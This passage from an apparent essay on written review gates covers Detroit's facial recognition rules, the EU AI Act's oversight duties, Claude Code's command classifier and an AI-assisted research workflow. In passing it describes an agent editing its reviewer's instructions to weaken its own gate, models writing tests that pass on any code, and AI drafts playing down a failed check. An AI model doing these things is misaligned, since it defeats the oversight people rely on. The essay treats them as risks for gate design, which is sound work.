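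The Milwaukee police are an example of the fourth premise. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) describes a February 2026 meeting of the city's Fire and Police Commission. A police inspector told the commissioners that his department was still using facial recognition "as needed", and it emerged that the department had no internal procedures for this. One commissioner said she hadn't known about the continued use. The police announced a moratorium the next day.

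The commissioners couldn't inspect the gate, but they could object to the whole practice, and their objections helped end it. A written rule might not have changed the outcome, since the same commissioner said public opposition would have been enough for her even if the technology were excellent.

All four premises matter less when one person sets the threshold, does the review and deals with the mistakes. A developer who accepts a bad unit test mostly wastes their own time. If a team spends ten hours agreeing on a gate that saves an average of one minute per test, it needs 600 tests to recover the time. For small jobs, the reviewer's own threshold or the developer's default is good enough.

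### The arrest of Robert Williams

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photos. It returns a list of possible matches, which an investigator looks through (Michigan Public, 2025). At most one person on the list can be the person in the picture, so most or all of the matches must be wrong.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shoplifting he had nothing to do with. Facial recognition software had wrongly picked out his driver's licence photo, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). Williams spent 30 hours in jail. The city later paid him $300,000 to settle his lawsuit, without admitting liability.

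A person did check the match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose lawyers represented Williams, says in its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) that police put the photo the software had found into a lineup and showed it to a witness. They did the same in Detroit's other known wrongful arrests of this kind.

The lineup adds little independent evidence here, because the software chose the suspect for looking like the culprit and a witness may make the same mistake. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is an even chance that the software has found the culprit, and a witness picks out a real culprit 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an unrelated innocent person 10% of the time, picking the suspect raises the probability of guilt to 86%. If the witness would pick an innocent person who looks like the culprit 40% of the time,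 the probability rises only to 60%.

### Detroit's three sets of rules

Detroit has at different times had no written gate, a weak one and a strict one for police use of facial recognition. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the city had no policy on the technology when police used it to identify Williams.

The Detroit police adopted their first facial recognition policy in 2019. The ACLU of Maryland quotes its warning that a match is an investigative lead and "NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION". Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the policy also said a match could not be the only basis for an arrest. In 2023, while this policy was in force, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking after a false match. She was eight months pregnant and spent 11 hours in a cell. A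 match followed by a lineup satisfied the rule against relying on a match alone, although both could be wrong for the same reason.

After Woodruff sued, the police chief promised that two captains would review arrest warrants in such cases (Insurance Journal, 2023) and that a supervisor would confirm an independent reason to suspect someone before a lineup (Cwiek, 2023). The settlement with Williams in June 2024 made rules like these enforceable in court. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the full text. A match now has to pass through these stages:

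1. **Search.** Police may search only for suspects in violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, using a still image. An examiner must reject an image of unsuitable quality.
2. **Lead.** A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with the first examiner's match, and all three sign it.
3. **Lineup.** A supervisor must first confirm that reliable evidence other than the match links the suspect to the crime. Police can't use the photo that the software found. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows the witness one photo at a time.
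4. **Arrest.** Police need further independent, reliable evidence beyond the match and the lineup. Two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing.
5. **Charges.** Police must give the prosecutor the forms from the search, which may then reach the defence.

Williams's case would have failed at the first stage, because shoplifting isn't on the list of crimes. The rules also ban some uses completely, including searches of live or recorded video and searches to establish someone's immigration status.

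The forms must record how many other photos of the suspect the database contains. If the database has six photos of a man and the software picked out only one, the other five are evidence against the match. The A-Lab's automated analysis had no similar check for evidence against its conclusions.

The extra signatures probably help less than the evidence rules. Both examiners and the supervisor compare the same two faces, so they may all make the same mistake. Phone records or DNA can contradict a match no matter how similar the faces look. But the rules don't define "reliable", so a commander who wants an arrest could still accept weak evidence.

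### What happened after the settlement

Detroit police made 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. Biometric Update attributes the fall partly to the lawsuits and the settlement.

The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists no searches that violated the policy that year, up to 28 December, by the department's own count. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can work out the precision of its leads.

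With so few searches, we couldn't conclude much from an absence of new wrongful arrests either. The 100 searches in 2023 led to one known wrongful arrest. If the new rules made no difference to accuracy, nine searches a year would lead to one about every 11 years. The rules seem to have prevented harm mainly by reducing the number of searches. That may also have left some crimes unsolved, but nobody seems to have measured this.

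The settlement required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads between 2017 and August 2023. If police had only a match, or only a match and a lineup, they had to tell the prosecutor. The audit's results could show how often the old gate failed, but they don't seem to be public.

Williams and the ACLU still oppose any police use of facial recognition. But they regard the agreement as a national model for departments that use it anyway, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

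### The European Union's two-person rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The developer builds in the safeguards or identifies those that the operator should put in place, which is similar to the two agreeing on a gate. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system.

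For remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face, the article also bars the operator from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement where they consider it disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum, the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

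Separate checks are better than asking one person to confirm another's answer. But as with two automated gates, the second check adds less when both make the same mistakes, and two people who look at the same blurred image are likely to make some of the same mistakes even if they work separately.

Unlike Detroit's current policy, Article 14 doesn't require other evidence, but Article 26 bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on an after-the-fact biometric search. Detroit's 2019 policy had a similar rule, and a lineup was enough to satisfy it. The same could happen in Europe if police procedures don't specify what counts as independent evidence.

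These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date covers biometric identification, so there is no record yet of how well the two-person rule works.

### Objections to written gates

The most serious objection is that an operator may write a lenient gate because someone else bears the harm. Until Detroit faced lawsuits, a false match harmed Williams and Woodruff far more than it harmed the police. Letting reviewers set their own thresholds doesn't solve this, because they usually work for the operator. Detroit's gate became stricter because people other than the police had power over it. Williams's lawyers negotiated the terms, a civilian board approved the policy, and a judge can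 enforce it until June 2028. If a gate can seriously harm outsiders, an agreement between only the developer and the operator isn't enough.

People can also learn to satisfy a written rule without achieving its purpose. Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that this will happen to any automated filter for scientific papers. If a filter rewards results that hold up under many variations of an analysis, authors will neglect promising methods whose gains are uneven. She thinks a filter that nobody can game is an unrealistic goal.

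Unwritten standards can also be gamed. Someone who knows that reviewers trust long, confident reports can have a model write one. Hullman proposes that anyone who introduces a filter should specify what it detects, what decision it informs, when it would fail and how people might adapt to it. Operators can specify all this for a gate and still keep some parts unpredictable, such as which accepted candidates they will recheck.

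A third objection is that putting numbers on harms gives false precision. Suppose a correct arrest is worth $50,000 to the public and a wrongful one costs somewhere between $300,000 and $10 million (only the $300,000 comes from a real case, and it is a settlement rather than a measure of harm). The threshold could then be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.995, which is too wide a range to justify a cut-off of, say, 0.93. But Detroit has no data showing that a match alone reaches even 0.86, so a rule against arresting people on a match alone is reasonable anywhere in the range. An operator should write down the range and use only rules that are justified at every point in it.

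Some decisions depend on expertise that is hard to put into rules. Hullman considers AI well suited to basic integrity checks, such as whether a paper's citations exist, but finds no set of signals that reliably identifies good science. In one of her calculations, knowing whether a result was statistically significant helped to judge the signal-to-noise ratio, but not whether the reported effect was in the right direction.

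A written gate can leave room for such judgement by specifying the minimum evidence and letting an expert decide whether it is convincing. Where accepting a bad candidate would do serious harm, the expert should be free to reject a candidate that meets the minimum, but not to accept one that doesn't. This will stop some good candidates, so the operator should recheck a sample of the rejections.

The last objection is that naming a reviewer may only give the organisation somebody to blame. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over. Detroit's police chief at the time said Williams's arrest "had nothing to do with the technology" and blamed poor investigative work (iNFOnews, *Detroit says 'shoddy' work led to arrest tied to technology*). The investigation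 was poor, but the department had also given detectives the software without a policy and, according to the lawsuit, without training.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. A policy can therefore make a faulty system seem safe when it isn't. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they deploy it.

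This objection is correct about gates that require only a name and a signature. The testers who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands would have been responsible on paper for all the others. A written gate should therefore include the reviewer's measured miss rate, and the operator should answer for the errors the reviewer is expected to miss. Detroit's rules only partly do this. They require training and commanders' approval but no test of how often examiners confirm false matches, and an officer who breaks the rules faces dismissal.

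### Written gates in software

In Claude Code, part of the gate comes from the developer and part from the operator. Anthropic writes the fixed instructions that its classifier uses to work out what a command would do and whether the user authorised it. The operator can edit three other parts:

- **The environment** lists the code repositories, storage and services that the operator trusts. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository in which the user is working.
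- **Block rules** describe actions to stop. There are more than 20 by default, covering actions such as deleting cloud storage, disabling logs and releasing software to customers.
- **Exceptions** allow harmless actions that match a block rule. One default exception lets the agent install software packages that the project already lists as requirements.

The classifier checks the block rules first, then the exceptions, and then what the user asked for. Anthropic has since added hard denials, which the classifier is meant never to approve, even if the user asks. They cover sending code or secrets to outside parties, and a company can add hard denials of its own. A user who wants to do one of these things has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

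When a session enters automatic mode, Anthropic also suspends any user-set permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier. I think it's sensible for the developer to set a minimum standard based on its tests and for the operator to add facts that the developer can't know.

Many operators will probably keep the defaults, which leaves the threshold largely with Anthropic. But a company's administrators can choose for everyone, as Garner Health did when it made automatic mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

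Trębacz and colleagues want teams using OpenAI's code reviewer to be able to set the balance between missed bugs and false alarms in a file called AGENTS.md, and each repository or package can have its own file. These instructions don't guarantee any particular precision, so teams still have to check what share of the reviewer's comments is right.

A team that keeps its gate in a repository file should require a person to approve every edit, because if the agent that writes the code can also edit the reviewer's instructions, it can weaken its own gate. Claude Code's default rules similarly block the agent from changing its permission settings, and Detroit's police need their civilian board's approval for any change to the policy.

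Written instructions also still need interpretation, and Claude Code's classifier sometimes misreads what a user has agreed to.

### Decisions made before the results are visible

A reviewer who knows that a result is exciting may accept weaker evidence for it. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a workflow for AI-assisted social science that tries to prevent this. Language models propose research questions, criticise methods and write drafts, while fixed code prepares the data and runs the statistics. Before seeing the results, a researcher has to approve the question and then the method for separating cause from correlation. The researcher also has to approve publication at the end.

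Zhu and colleagues ran this workflow 100 times and compared it with 100 runs in which the same model also wrote the data and statistics code and no human approved anything. Three experts judged the results and found critical failures in 16% of the runs with the workflow and 72% of those without it.

That comparison overstates how well the workflow produces sound research, because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the researcher refused to publish a flawed study. In the runs with the workflow, 35% lacked a credible method for establishing cause, but only 16% counted as failures. At least 19 of the 100 runs therefore had a serious flaw but weren't counted as failures, presumably because a person had stopped the study. A fairer comparison of how often the research was flawed is at least 35% against 72%. The 16% is still a useful measure of how much bad work got past the last gate,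 but the paper doesn't report how many sound studies the researchers refused.

In one run, the model proposed to study whether a rural health insurance scheme in China reduced inflammation, using city residents for comparison. The method works only if the two groups followed similar trends before the scheme began, and a statistical test showed they hadn't. Early AI-written drafts played this down, but the researcher refused to publish. An operator could make that judgement a written rule by agreeing in advance that a study can't be reported as showing causation if it fails the test.

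A smaller experiment of 80 runs tried to separate the effect of the human decisions from that of the fixed code.

| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Code written by the model | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Each cell had only 20 runs. Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with human decisions and 21 of 40 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment also didn't vary when people saw the results, so we don't know how much deciding beforehand helped. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how long the researchers spent on each decision or what the researchers looked at.

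But deciding beforehand takes little effort, and operators can do it for other gates too. Police, for example, can agree on what would count as independent evidence before they see whose face the facial recognition software returns.

### A specimen gate

The first gate below is for the unit tests from the earlier examples. The second is for facial recognition in a police investigation and borrows from Detroit's rules. Both include an entry for gaming, as Hullman recommends. The numbers are illustrative, and an operator would replace them with its own.

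| | Unit tests written by a model | Face matches in a police investigation |
|---|---|---|
| **A good candidate is** | A test that passes on correct code and fails on faulty code | A match to the person who committed the crime |
| **Evidence required** | The test passes now and fails when someone adds a deliberate bug | A clear still image, plus evidence of another kind, such as phone records or DNA |
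| **Not evidence** | The model's explanation or stated confidence | The match score, or a lineup based on the match |
| **Who decides** | The developer responsible for the code | Two examiners, working separately, decide on the lead; two commanders decide on the arrest |
| **Threshold** | Accept above 0.75, review from 0.125 to 0.75, discard below | No score is high enough to skip review |
| **Never accepted** | Tests that delete other tests or contact live systems | Searches for minor crimes; arrests based only on a match and a lineup |
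| **If nobody has time to review** | Accept above 0.33, discard the rest | Discard the match |
| **Reviewer's discretion** | Accept or reject without giving a reason | Reject for any reason; accept only with written reasons and the required evidence |
| **Likely gaming** | The model writes tests that pass on any code | Investigators look only for evidence that supports the match |
| **How to measure errors** | Recheck 50 accepted tests a month | Plant searches for people who aren't in the database and publish how many false matches examiners confirm |
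| **Who answers for mistakes** | The team, which fixes or deletes the test | The police department, which compensates the person and gives the defence the full file |
| **Who can change the gate** | The team, whenever the model or the code changes | A civilian board, at a public meeting |
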